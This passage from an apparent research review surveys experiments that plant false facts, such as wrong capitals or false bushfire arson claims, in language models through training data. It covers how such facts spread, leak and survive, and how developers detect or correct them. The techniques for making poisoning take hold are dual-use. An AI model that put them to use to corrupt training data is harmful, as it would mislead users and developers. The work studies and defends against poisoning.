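A model can link France with the euro without using Paris as an intermediate step, so a correct short answer doesn't show that the model has rejected the planted capital. An assistant that writes out its reasoning is closer to the second format, so written reasoning might carry a planted fact into more answers. That would fit the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which longer reasoning didn't restore the truth.

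### A false story about bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation that paired a false number with a false story. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales, Australia, had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. The police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

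The researchers trained a small model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs for each. (The paper's main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix calls it Qwen2.5-1.5B.) The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Each model then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the requests contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

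The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. It was especially common in briefings, appearing in 7 of 9 answers. The three runs on the false posts varied a lot, with 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12 each.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching only for the planted number would have missed more than half of the false accounts. Models trained on the corrected posts gave a wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as the models trained on the false posts.

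A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately, with 12 answers for each combination.

| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the story from the wording, regardless of the number that appeared with it. One model gave the correct number of people, 24, and described them as arrested for arson.

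The models also gave the exact planted number less often as training went on. When asked directly how many people police had charged, models trained on the false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies about a quarter of the way through training, but in only 3 of 48 at the end. Most of the early answers of 183 had changed to 133. As a stand-in for decisions based on the number, Tian and Rizoiu checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true count is 24, so an answer above either threshold was wrong for that check. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 of the 96 checks, even as 183 became rarer.

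Wrong results also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the false posts don't account for all of this rise. The models trained on corrected posts ended at 48. Training on the false posts led to worse decisions than neutral training or training on corrected posts, but the small model had trouble with the number in every condition, and no finished model gave 24.

The bushfire story spread to other requests more readily than the false capitals spread to the game, probably because a briefing is much like the posts, so the model can repeat a phrase it has learned. The game requires the model to judge a group of cities in a form that the training sentences never used.

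### Why a model may not reverse a fact

Planted facts spread poorly partly because of the order in which the training text states them. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then asked for the description given the name and for the name given the description. They used 30 facts for each order, with 30 wordings of each. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts containing the description when the training text had put the description first, but for none when it had put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more likely than a random one from the same set.

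Next-word training helps explain this result. The sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" trains a model to predict Berlin from France but not France from Berlin, so the model may still complete "Berlin is the capital of" with "Germany".

Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the effect does not come from a general inability to reverse statements. An assistant that fetches a page with a false claim can therefore use the claim in both directions, while one trained on the same page may be able to use it in only one.

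Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%. That test is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data.

Models newer than GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) have the same problem when trained in the ordinary way. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights and found accuracy near 0% on reversed facts, even though they had shown the model many other facts in both directions as examples of how the relation reverses.

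A different training method helped. Before each full sentence, the researchers placed a copy with some words blanked out, so that the model sometimes had to predict the earlier name from the later one. Reversal accuracy rose to 45.0% for invented celebrities and 16.7% for comparisons between nonsense words. When they never blanked out the earlier name, accuracy fell back to zero. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept ordinary next-word prediction but changed the training data, and a model with a billion weights then succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks. Training can therefore partly overcome the limitation, and how far a planted fact spreads may depend on how developers train future models.

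False capitals are harder to test in reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence does not always give a valid reverse question. If a model is trained on the claim that the capital of France is Berlin and then asked which country Berlin is the capital of, the planted fact competes with the correct one. The model may answer "Germany" because of the direction of training, the older fact or both.

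In a small experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B model so heavily on false capitals that it gave the planted answer to all 55 direct prompts, including 11 that stated the true capital. The model still gave the true answer to 10 of 11 reversed questions and 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions, and it rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them.

A planted fact about anatomy showed the same dependence on format. After training on text that put the spleen on the right side of the body, Qwen3.5-9B favoured the false location on all 12 direct probes but answered both MMLU questions about the spleen's location correctly. Two questions are a very small sample, but they show how a standard exam can miss a planted fact even when it covers the subject.

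### Facts that need several steps

Two benchmarks from 2023 test the spread of a changed fact more systematically. RippleEdits, from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tests whether a model also updates related facts that should change along with an edited one. If Berlin were the capital of France, the French capital would lie on the Spree instead of the Seine. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, uses questions that combine a changed fact with others, such as which river runs through the capital of the country where someone was born. Both were built to test direct edits to a model's weights, so a poor result on them is weak evidence by itself about training on false text.

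In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and Wu studied ordinary training and offer an explanation for why a learned fact may not show up beyond the direct question. They distinguish learning that two names appear together from learning how they are related. Suppose a model has only learned to write "Copperton" after "Andoria", an invented country, and "capital". It can answer a simple question about Andoria's capital without being able to use the fact elsewhere.

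One test used 20 invented countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. One set of training texts stated the facts plainly in ten different wordings. After training on these, the models gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had learned which words go together but did not take "not" into account.

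The other set expressed each fact through a temporary label. In a version with real cities, the text would label London red, Paris green and Rome blue, then state that the capital of France is green. Paris appears with France no more often than London or Rome does, so the model can't predict the text from word pairs alone and has to connect the capital with the city through the colour.

The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 answered every simple question correctly, whether it was trained on plain statements or indirect ones. On two-step questions, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it scored 38.8% after the plain statements and 92.5% after the indirect ones. The gap was similar on reversed questions, at 52.5% and 97.5%. (The 52.5% is far above the near-zero results of Berglund and colleagues, probably because the tests differ. The prompt here included five worked examples.)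 The 70-billion-weight version did no better on two-step questions after plain statements, scoring 35.0%.

Another experiment suggests that the easy word pairs interfere with more useful learning. After training the model on the plain statements, the researchers reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their original weights and trained it on the same text again. Its score on two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%.

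The gap was smaller for real facts. Zhang, Li and Wu trained the same 8-billion-weight model on recent changes to Wikipedia, taken from a version of MQuAKE. Its score on multi-step questions rose from 27.4% to 61.3% after training on plain statements and to 74.6% after training on indirect ones. Before this training, the model answered 81.3% of the single-step questions correctly, so many of the facts were not new to it.

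These results help explain why planted facts spread much more widely in Slocum and colleagues' study than in the capital-guessing game. Tian and Rizoiu's false sentences came from five templates and only stated the capital, so a model could predict them from word pairs. The synthetic documents used each false claim in explanations, examples and consequences, and more varied documents improved the model's use of the fact in other tasks. The studies also differ in model size and amount of false text, so variety may be only part of the reason.

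Zhang, Li and Wu used invented countries and true updates. A false claim that Berlin is the capital of France has to compete with everything the model has already learned about Paris, including its river, its airports and its mayor. The planted sentences don't directly change those facts, which can still lead the model to a correct answer in a task with several steps.

### Other languages and other tasks

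A fact planted in English can affect answers in another language, but the evidence is mixed on how strongly. Churina and colleagues asked their Qwen2.5 models the same questions in English and Russian, with translations by a native speaker. As training on the false text continued, the models gave fewer correct answers in both languages. They increasingly gave the planted answer in English, while more of their Russian answers were ambiguous, matching neither the true answer nor the planted one.

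The Russian results are hard to interpret, because a model can lose the true answer without learning the false one. Further training on English text may also have made the models worse at Russian, even if the text was true. Slocum and colleagues found no such weakening in Russian or three other languages, but they used a much larger model and more varied documents. A Russian test of a model trained on true English statements would show how much of the difference comes from the planted facts.

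Churina and colleagues also tested the models on broader tasks. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on a test of preferred assistant responses hardly changed, with no significant difference in six of eight conditions. The models did worse on Garak, a set of probes for security and reliability. Their scores fell most on questions that push a model to defend a wrong answer, requests for malicious software, and attempts to override instructions.

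These declines are poor evidence that the false facts themselves spread. It's hard to see how a wrong capital or atomic number would make a model more willing to write malicious software. More likely, long training on short posts weakened habits the models had learned in post-training.

### Leaks into unrelated answers

A new fact can also turn up where it has no logical place. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on single invented passages, one of which linked joy with the colour vermilion. After training on that passage, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion, and it used the word for sand and human skin too. The researchers call this priming.

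They had Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 passages around 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs and foods. Each passage went into 20 to 40 successive training batches, in place of one of the eight ordinary texts in each batch. The researchers then gave the model openings on the same theme but unrelated to the passage, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and calculated a priming score, which is the average over all of these openings of

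P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

The score is a ratio, so it can be large even for a word that remains rare. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the score is 100, but the model would write the word only once in a thousand answers. The sample answers show that the rise is sometimes big enough to affect what the model writes.

How much a keyword showed up in unrelated contexts, an effect called priming, depended mainly on how unexpected the keyword was in its passage. Priming was common when the model gave the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and there was very little above that level. This held for versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, all now several generations old. Three appearances of a passage, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

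Sun and colleagues also tested whether the priming occurred because the keyword was surprising. They rewrote the 48 passages with the most priming to lead up to the keyword more gradually, which made the keyword less surprising but kept the content. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about half in the other two models, while the models still learned the original passage.

An earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), found similar leaks from facts that conflict with what a model has already learned. After training on a false statement that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, a model also used "79" for their running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. Training on ordinary facts or randomly jumbled words caused much less leakage.

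A planted colour spread mostly to other questions about colours and much less to questions about countries or jobs. By analogy, after training on the falsehood about France, a model might name Berlin as the capital of other countries but would be less likely to mention it in an answer about food. Priming was much less predictable from the keyword's probability when the passage was in the prompt instead of the training data.

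This may explain part of an earlier result from Peng and colleagues, in which false text about Nvidia also increased errors about its competitor AMD. It also suggests that a wildly implausible capital for France would be more likely than a plausible one to leak into answers about other countries, where a tester might notice it without asking about France. The results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that the implausible capital would also be harder to plant.

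## What measurements inside the model show

A model that names Berlin as the capital of France may have lost the link to Paris, or it may have kept both links, with the one to Berlin now stronger. To find out which, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The evidence so far suggests that the true fact often survives in some form, though none of the methods measures this directly.

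A language model processes text in a stack of layers, keeping a long list of numbers for each token. In every layer, attention updates each list with information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms the result. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

### Tracing a fact to particular layers

Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing to find which activations matter for a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt about a subject such as the Space Needle, then repeated it with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". In further noisy runs, they restored the original activation at one token and one layer at a time. The right answer tended to come back when they restored middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and the feed-forward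 networks there accounted for much of the effect.

Editing experiments seemed to confirm this. Rank-One Model Editing worked best at that same token, and the new answer carried over best to other wordings with edits around layer 18. Ordinary fine-tuning on a changed fact was much less precise. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it always changed the target answer, but the model then also gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of test prompts about similar subjects.

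*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing result on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, where layers 3 to 10 depended most on the feed-forward networks relative to attention. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* questions whether tracing shows where a fact is stored. If it did, edits should work best in the layers that tracing identifies. The paper tests this by predicting the success of each edit, first from the edited layer alone and then from the layer and the tracing result together. Adding the tracing result explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in success. Some layers are better to edit than others, but tracing a particular fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

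A false fact can take effect through layers other than those where tracing locates the true fact. Training on false text is even less limited to particular layers than an edit is, because it usually changes many layers at once.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

Churina and colleagues looked for the layers in which the planted answer overtakes the true one. They used the logit lens, which gets a provisional answer from each layer by applying the model's output matrix to that layer's activation and skipping the remaining layers. They then subtracted the score of the planted answer's first token from the score of the true answer's first token.

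In the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, which has 36 layers, the preference turned strongly negative, favoring the false answer, only near the final layers. After training on only false statements, the average difference stayed within about 0.6 of zero up to layer 27, and almost all of the false answer's final lead appeared after that. Training on 90% false text produced a similar pattern with a smaller final lead of 4.5 units. With equal amounts of true and false text, the difference turned negative only in the last few layers.

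The layer at which the planted answer took the lead varied a lot between facts. In the model trained on the claim that the tiger is the fastest animal, the cheetah was still ahead by 2 to 3 units up to layer 24. Its lead began to collapse at layer 26, and by the last layer the tiger was ahead by 11.5. For a question about the zebra, the planted answer "okapi" took the lead as early as layer 9.

Churina and colleagues infer that the model retrieves the right answer and then fails to keep it. The cheetah example fits that account, but the averages don't support it well. A difference near zero in the middle layers means that neither answer is ahead, so it isn't evidence that the true one is intact. In the run with only 10% false text, the true answer also gained most of its lead in the last layers. Any answer to these questions, true or false, may become readable only in the late layers.

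The readings from the earliest layers mean even less. Churina and colleagues cite a lead of 18 units for the cheetah at layer 0 as a sign that early knowledge survives. But layer 0 comes before any attention, so the score depends only on the question's final token and the two answer words, not on the rest of the question.

### Copying activations from a clean model

The logit lens reads activations but doesn't show whether they cause the false answer. Churina and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the same question through a clean model and a poisoned one, copied the clean activation at the final prompt token into one layer of the poisoned model, and let the poisoned model finish. They counted an answer as rescued if the poisoned model's preference switched from the false answer back to the true one.

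Patching restored up to 56.8% of the flipped answers. It worked best in the last layers of both models, layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-weight model and 19 to 24 of the smallest one. Replacing three neighbouring layers worked no better than replacing the best single layer. In a related test, the researchers switched off individual attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Only a few heads had a large effect. In the 3-billion-weight model these were mostly in late layers, but the smallest model had some as early as layer 1.

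A rescue proves only that the poisoned model's remaining layers can still turn a clean activation into the right answer. The poisoned model may no longer contain that answer itself, since the copied activation supplies it. This matters most at the last layer, where a patch replaces nearly everything that determines the first word. Success there is almost guaranteed if the clean model favours the true answer, so the rate is lower than expected. The clean model may have been wrong on some questions, or training may have changed the poisoned model's output matrix.

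A better test would copy activations within the poisoned model, from a prompt it still answers correctly to one where it gives the planted answer. If this restored the true answer, that answer must have come from the poisoned model's own weights.

Churina and colleagues also report that strong false preferences are harder to rescue, but their numbers point the other way. The correlation between an answer's starting difference and its largest gain from patching was −0.74 in the 3-billion-weight model and −0.58 in the smallest. A negative correlation here means that the most strongly poisoned answers gained the most. (A large gain can still be too small to bring the true answer back into the lead.)

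Their paper gives two conflicting accounts of what happens to the true fact. The abstract describes misinformation as replacing the model's internal representations of facts, while the appendix suggests that training on false text may disrupt the final choice of answer without destroying stored knowledge. The experiments don't show which account is correct. Few other studies have tried to find out, since most research on conflicting facts examines conflicts between the prompt and knowledge stored in the model's weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which applies the same two techniques to conflicts within the training data, identifies only two notable earlier studies of such conflicts.

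### Facts that survive without appearing in answers

Studies of forgetting give more direct evidence that a fact can remain in the weights after a model stops giving it as an answer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one new fact after another and tracked the log probability of a sentence stating each fact. For some facts taught by repeated statements, the model later got every question wrong, but the sentences stating those facts kept about 69% of their original gain in log probability. In 68.8% of these wrong answers, the model gave the most recently taught fact instead.

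In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), researchers pretrained a small model on two sets of facts, then trained it only on new ones. Its recall of one old set collapsed. As training continued, recall recovered even though the old facts never reappeared, then slowly declined again. According to the paper's analysis, the new training had shifted all the old representations together, which hid the old facts without erasing them. When the researchers changed where the new answers lay, the model forgot the old facts steadily instead.

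In both studies, the new facts were mostly about other things, whereas false sentences about the capital of France directly contradict the true fact. Some knowledge of the true fact could survive training on them too, but probably less than 69%.

### Probes for truth

To build a truth probe, the kind of classifier that Slocum and colleagues applied to their planted facts, researchers run statements with known labels through a model and look for a direction in its activations that separates the true ones from the false. The simplest version takes the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones, which gives a direction θ. For a new statement with activation x, the probe's output is

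σ(θ · x)

where σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study posted on a forum, used such probes to test whether planting one false fact affects how a model represents truth in general. Its author trained two Llama 3 models on synthetic documents about three false claims: bad instructions for baking cakes, an invented dwarf planet, and mathematics whose results depend on location. The probes then scored 40 plain statements unrelated to these claims, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China. The table gives their average outputs.

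| Training text | True statements, 8B | False statements, 8B | Gap, 8B | Gap, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| False: cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| False: dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| False: mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Travel booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 | not tested |
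| Ordinary maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | not tested |

Training on each false claim narrowed the gap between true and false statements, even when the author fitted a new probe afterwards. The author concludes that false facts in particular make true statements harder to separate from false ones. However, training on ordinary maths problems narrowed the gap by 0.13, nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for the false claims. In the larger model, the gap also narrowed more as the number of false documents increased, from 40,000 about cakes to 80,000 about mathematics. Training on a large amount of text about an unusual subject could explain both patterns. Training on the same number of accurate documents about baking would show whether falsehood has an additional effect.

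The study also measured how much each planted claim changed the probe's scores for related statements. In the larger model, the score for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while the average for related statements hardly changed. Scores for related statements shifted in the expected direction for all three claims in the smaller model, but clearly for only the mathematics claim in the larger one. Scores that started near 0 or 1 changed the most, which the author takes as a sign that extreme confidence does not make them stable. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a score near 0 has more room to rise than to fall, but the unrelated control statements showed no such trend.

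Sutradhar and Roger looked for a more specific sign that a model registers a claim as false. Their Jacobian lens is a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how an activation in a middle layer will affect the final output. They used it to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" showed up while the model produced an answer based on a false fact.

Words such as "wrong" appeared much more inside the original model when its prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, they did not appear for that fact but still appeared for others. The loss of this sign of rejection is evidence against the idea that such models merely repeat a claim they still represent as false, but it doesn't mean the true fact is gone. A model could still have the link to Paris without producing the word "wrong" at the mention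 of Berlin.

The original model doesn't normally write answers that accept the false fact, so the researchers had to feed it answers written by another model. The words might have been a reaction to that unfamiliar text. But the researchers found similar results when the models only read the prompt, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Traces of the subject

Some of the changes that training makes inside a model have little to do with truth. Minder and colleagues compared 33 specially trained models with their originals, including 20 trained on synthetic documents about false facts. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts, none about the planted facts, through both versions of each model and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens.

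The average difference still showed what the documents were about. When the researchers converted it into words for a model trained on false baking advice, they got terms such as "Culinary". When they scaled it up, added it to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake-baking methods. They gave this information to an AI agent, which also sent up to five prompts to each pair of models. The agent identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had ten times as many prompts but lacked this information.

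Minder and colleagues think these traces come from overfitting. The synthetic documents all deal with the same subject, so a model can predict them better by always leaning towards that subject. Removing the difference from the activations made the models worse at predicting these documents. It also made two of the three models better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect from overfitting.

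Mixing ordinary web text with the synthetic documents weakened the traces, and one web text for every ten of them was enough to make a large difference. With equal numbers of each, the agents on average could no longer identify even the subject. In the 1-billion-weight Llama model, however, the smallest addition brought the traces down to their normal level and also weakened the planted fact. The fact weakened less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A false fact can therefore take hold without a strong trace, but the two can weaken together.

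These traces show that a model has trained heavily on text about cakes, but they don't show that it has learned anything false about them. Documents with correct baking advice would presumably leave similar traces.

### Stating a falsehood while still representing the truth

Whether a model retains the true fact may affect more than its answers about that fact. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) tested whether false but harmless text can have the same effect.

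Researchers first trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and an extremely wrong one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. When the model was trained on wrong mathematics answers, the share of its answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the highest.

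The trained models wrote wrong answers to new questions, but they still assigned the highest probability to the true answer when the researchers listed the options. With a truth probe, the researchers found that the trained kind of wrong answer had become harder to distinguish from the truth. Whether the models appeared to retain the truth therefore depended on how the researchers measured it.

The researchers then planted single facts. From 20 candidates, they kept the 12 for which the model clearly represented the true version before this training. For each fact, a model answered 120 questions under a prompt that made it rely on the false version. One kind of prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, for example as if Remain had won the 2016 Brexit referendum, and never to admit that this was false. The other kind described a coherent world in which the claim was true. The researchers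 then removed the prompts and trained new models on only the questions and answers.

After training, every model asserted its false fact. To measure what remained of the true one, the researchers used a truth probe and calculated

(mean score of true statements − mean score of planted statements) / s

where s is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A large positive value means that the probe still ranks the true version higher, and a negative one that the planted version has overtaken it.

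Among the models trained on the instructed answers, those with higher values gave more misaligned answers. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of unrelated questions and 0.77 on another. The story version usually brought the value below zero. It also led to fewer misaligned answers than the instructed version for all 12 facts on the first question set and for 11 of 12 on the second. The two versions tied on the remaining fact, which was about mitochondria.

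Pluto was the outlier, with more misalignment than its value predicted. The paper excludes it from the correlation of 0.80 for the story version, and may also exclude it from the 0.96. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on so few facts. If the 12 facts were a random sample, a correlation of 0.77 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93.

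A strong correlation could also have another cause. The story version reduced misalignment most for textbook facts, such as those about Pluto and the largest ocean, and hardly at all for some recent news, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Falsehoods about textbook facts are more blatant, which could separately cause the model to retain more of the truth and to behave worse.

Comparing the two versions avoids this problem because each pair concerns the same fact, but the answers also differed in wording. A classifier that only counted words distinguished them with 89.3% accuracy, though it did little better than chance on a fact it hadn't been trained on. The instructed answers came from a model that was told to be wrong, which may have affected their style. Even where the probe gave similar values, the story version misaligned models less, so the surviving truth can't fully explain the difference.

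The single-fact experiments used only question-and-answer training with LoRA. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues haven't tested synthetic documents or full fine-tuning, so their result may not apply to false pages in a pretraining corpus. The result makes it more plausible that planted facts could have broad side effects, as Churina and colleagues suspected from their security tests. But the models in the single-fact experiments did not become consistently more willing to help with harmful requests. Compared with truthful training, false training slightly raised the harm score for the Brexit fact and lowered it for a fact about German cannabis law.

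### Whether a probe measures belief

All these conclusions depend on what a truth probe detects. Smith and colleagues object that a model which states a falsehood may be playing a role, or its context may have changed what it treats as true. A probe could then respond to the role or the context instead of anything lasting in the model.

There is evidence that context alone can reverse a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed prewritten conversations to a Gemma model, including a role-play about the spiritual power of chakras. For questions related to the conversation, the false answer came to look more factual than the true one. Readings for general questions stayed about the same, and the model's weights never changed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that adopting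 a historical persona shifts the internal representation of truth only part of the way.

Probes can also fail simply because a statement is negated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), early-layer probes trained on statements without negation labeled nearly all true negated statements false and nearly all false ones true. Middle-layer probes did well on statements with and without negation.

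One reply is that training probes on more varied data can fix much of this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shows that probes trained on certain kinds of lying don't carry over to ordinary factual statements, but a probe trained on all the kinds together works well on each. Another reply is that the experiments on planted facts test the models without the prompts that produced the false text, so a role-play instruction can't explain the probe's reading.

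The second reply answers the objection about context but not the one about role-play, because a model can learn a role from its training data. The models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues studied may have learned to act as an assistant that gives wrong answers on purpose. Such a model would still represent the truth and might also behave badly elsewhere, which is the pattern they found. In their first experiment, the models' activations also shifted towards dishonesty as the training answers became more wrong. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model held the belief. Slocum and colleagues challenged models and gave them tasks that depended on the planted fact, which comes closer to this than any probe does.

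Part of the dispute is over what "belief" means. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. By that definition, a model that reliably answers "Berlin" believes it, regardless of what a probe finds. Churina and colleagues define belief as a preference between two answers, so a model that almost never writes "Berlin" could also count as believing it. One of Tian and Rizoiu's models gave the planted answer every time but rejected the same claim when asked to judge it.

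## Attempts to detect and undo a planted fact

A developer who finds that a model names Berlin as the capital of France can train it on other text until the error fades, train it on the right answer, or make it unlearn the wrong one. Of the three, training on the right answer most reliably restores correct answers to direct questions, but in one experiment it badly damaged the model's ability to use those answers. Someone must also find the error first, and most detection methods are designed to find something other than false facts.

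### Waiting for the error to fade

The invented facts in Chang and colleagues' pretraining experiments faded as the models trained on other text, so a planted capital might fade too. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with replay, which is further training on text that doesn't mention the altered fact. They took three Qwen2.5-1.5B models trained on 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones per target country. They then trained each model for another 2,048 updates on 120 geography statements that left out those countries.

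After replay, the models began their answers with the planted city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. The number rose in all three runs.

Nothing in the replay text contradicted the false capitals, so no update directly lowered their probability. The increase may come from the format of the text. If the 120 statements were about as long as the earlier training sentences, training repeated each one roughly a thousand times. That repetition would train the models to answer a geography prompt with a name straight away, and a model that already gave Berlin a higher probability than Paris would then write Berlin more often.

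Using background text that the models had not trained on before didn't solve the problem either. In single runs by Tian and Rizoiu, a Llama model still gave the planted capital for 11 of the 12 target countries, and a Gemma model did so for all 12. These runs were short, at 128,000 tokens, and post-training in Graf and colleagues' experiments did remove most of a planted brand preference. But replay is the only one of the three remedies that a developer could use without knowing which fact is wrong, and so far it has not worked on false capitals.

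### Training on the true fact

Truthful correction trains the model on true statements of the altered fact, so the developer must already know which fact was altered. Tian and Rizoiu tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B models trained on data in which false statements had replaced every true one about the target capitals. After 2,048 updates on text with the true capitals, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, depending on the run.

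The same models then did slightly worse than chance in the capital-guessing game, where a fixed program uses the model's yes-or-no answers to pick one of eight cards. The program picked the true card on 10.8% of boards, compared with the 12.5% expected from random picks.

Any long stretch of extra training might do this, so the researchers gave clean models the same treatment. From each starting point, poisoned or clean, they trained one copy on the true target statements and another copy, for equally many updates, on text without the target countries. Let P be the game accuracy of a model with a poisoned starting point and A that of a model with a clean one. The comparison is

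(P after correction − P after replay) − (A after correction − A after replay)

The first bracket is how much more correction changes the poisoned model than an equal amount of other training does, and the second is the same measure for the clean model. If correction harmed both models equally, the result would be zero. In the three runs it was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points. The corrected clean models still found the true card on 88.4% of boards.

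Replay probably did some damage too, at least in the run with the smallest difference. The published ranges imply that the poisoned model in that run scored at most about 62% after replay, but every poisoned model scored at least 81% before any repair.

Before correction, the poisoned models had found the true card on 81.1% to 93.5% of boards, so the correction itself removed an ability that the false training had left mostly intact. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the factual answer "but not the decisions built on it", which wrongly suggests that the false training had ruined those decisions.

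The corrected models returned to the planted capitals on only 25 of 825 boards. On 696 boards, the model favoured the true capital in all five wordings of the direct question, but its answers in the game still led to a wrong card. Those answers contained almost no information, since the models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of those where it was not. Even on questions that put the true and planted capitals in the same group, the corrected poisoned models were right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

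Tian and Rizoiu don't identify the cause. The pattern of false facts may have contributed, because each target country's false capital was the true capital of another target country. The models therefore had to learn the wrong country for eleven cities and then relearn the right one, which might disturb what they had learned about these cities more than a single false capital would.

### How far the result extends

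The researchers planned to test three models (Qwen, SmolLM2 and Llama) on three kinds of fact: capitals, atomic numbers and US postal abbreviations. In six of the nine combinations, the clean models couldn't play the game well enough, so the researchers took those combinations no further. In the Llama experiment on capitals, correction restored the direct answers, but all three corrected clean models fell below 80% in the game, so a loss in the poisoned models could have come from the extra training alone. The Qwen experiment on postal abbreviations had a similar problem in one run. The finding therefore depends on three runs of one small model.

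Correction did much less harm when the false statements had been added beside true ones. In that study, both clean and poisoned models ended up favouring the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, and the poisoned models' accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. The false facts may not have caused this decline, because three of the six clean models given further training also finished below 80%. The difference between poisoned and clean models ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so the poisoned model scored higher in at least one run. Since false text on the web also appears alongside true text, this study is probably the better guide to a real repair.

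Some effect of the false training remained. After correction, the true capital's typical lead over the planted one was 4.5 to 5.1 natural-log units in the poisoned models and 12.9 to 16.8 in the clean ones. When prompted to use the planted capital, the corrected poisoned models chose it on 125 of 165 boards and the corrected clean models on 72. A new batch of false text would presumably overturn the smaller lead more easily, but nobody has tested this.

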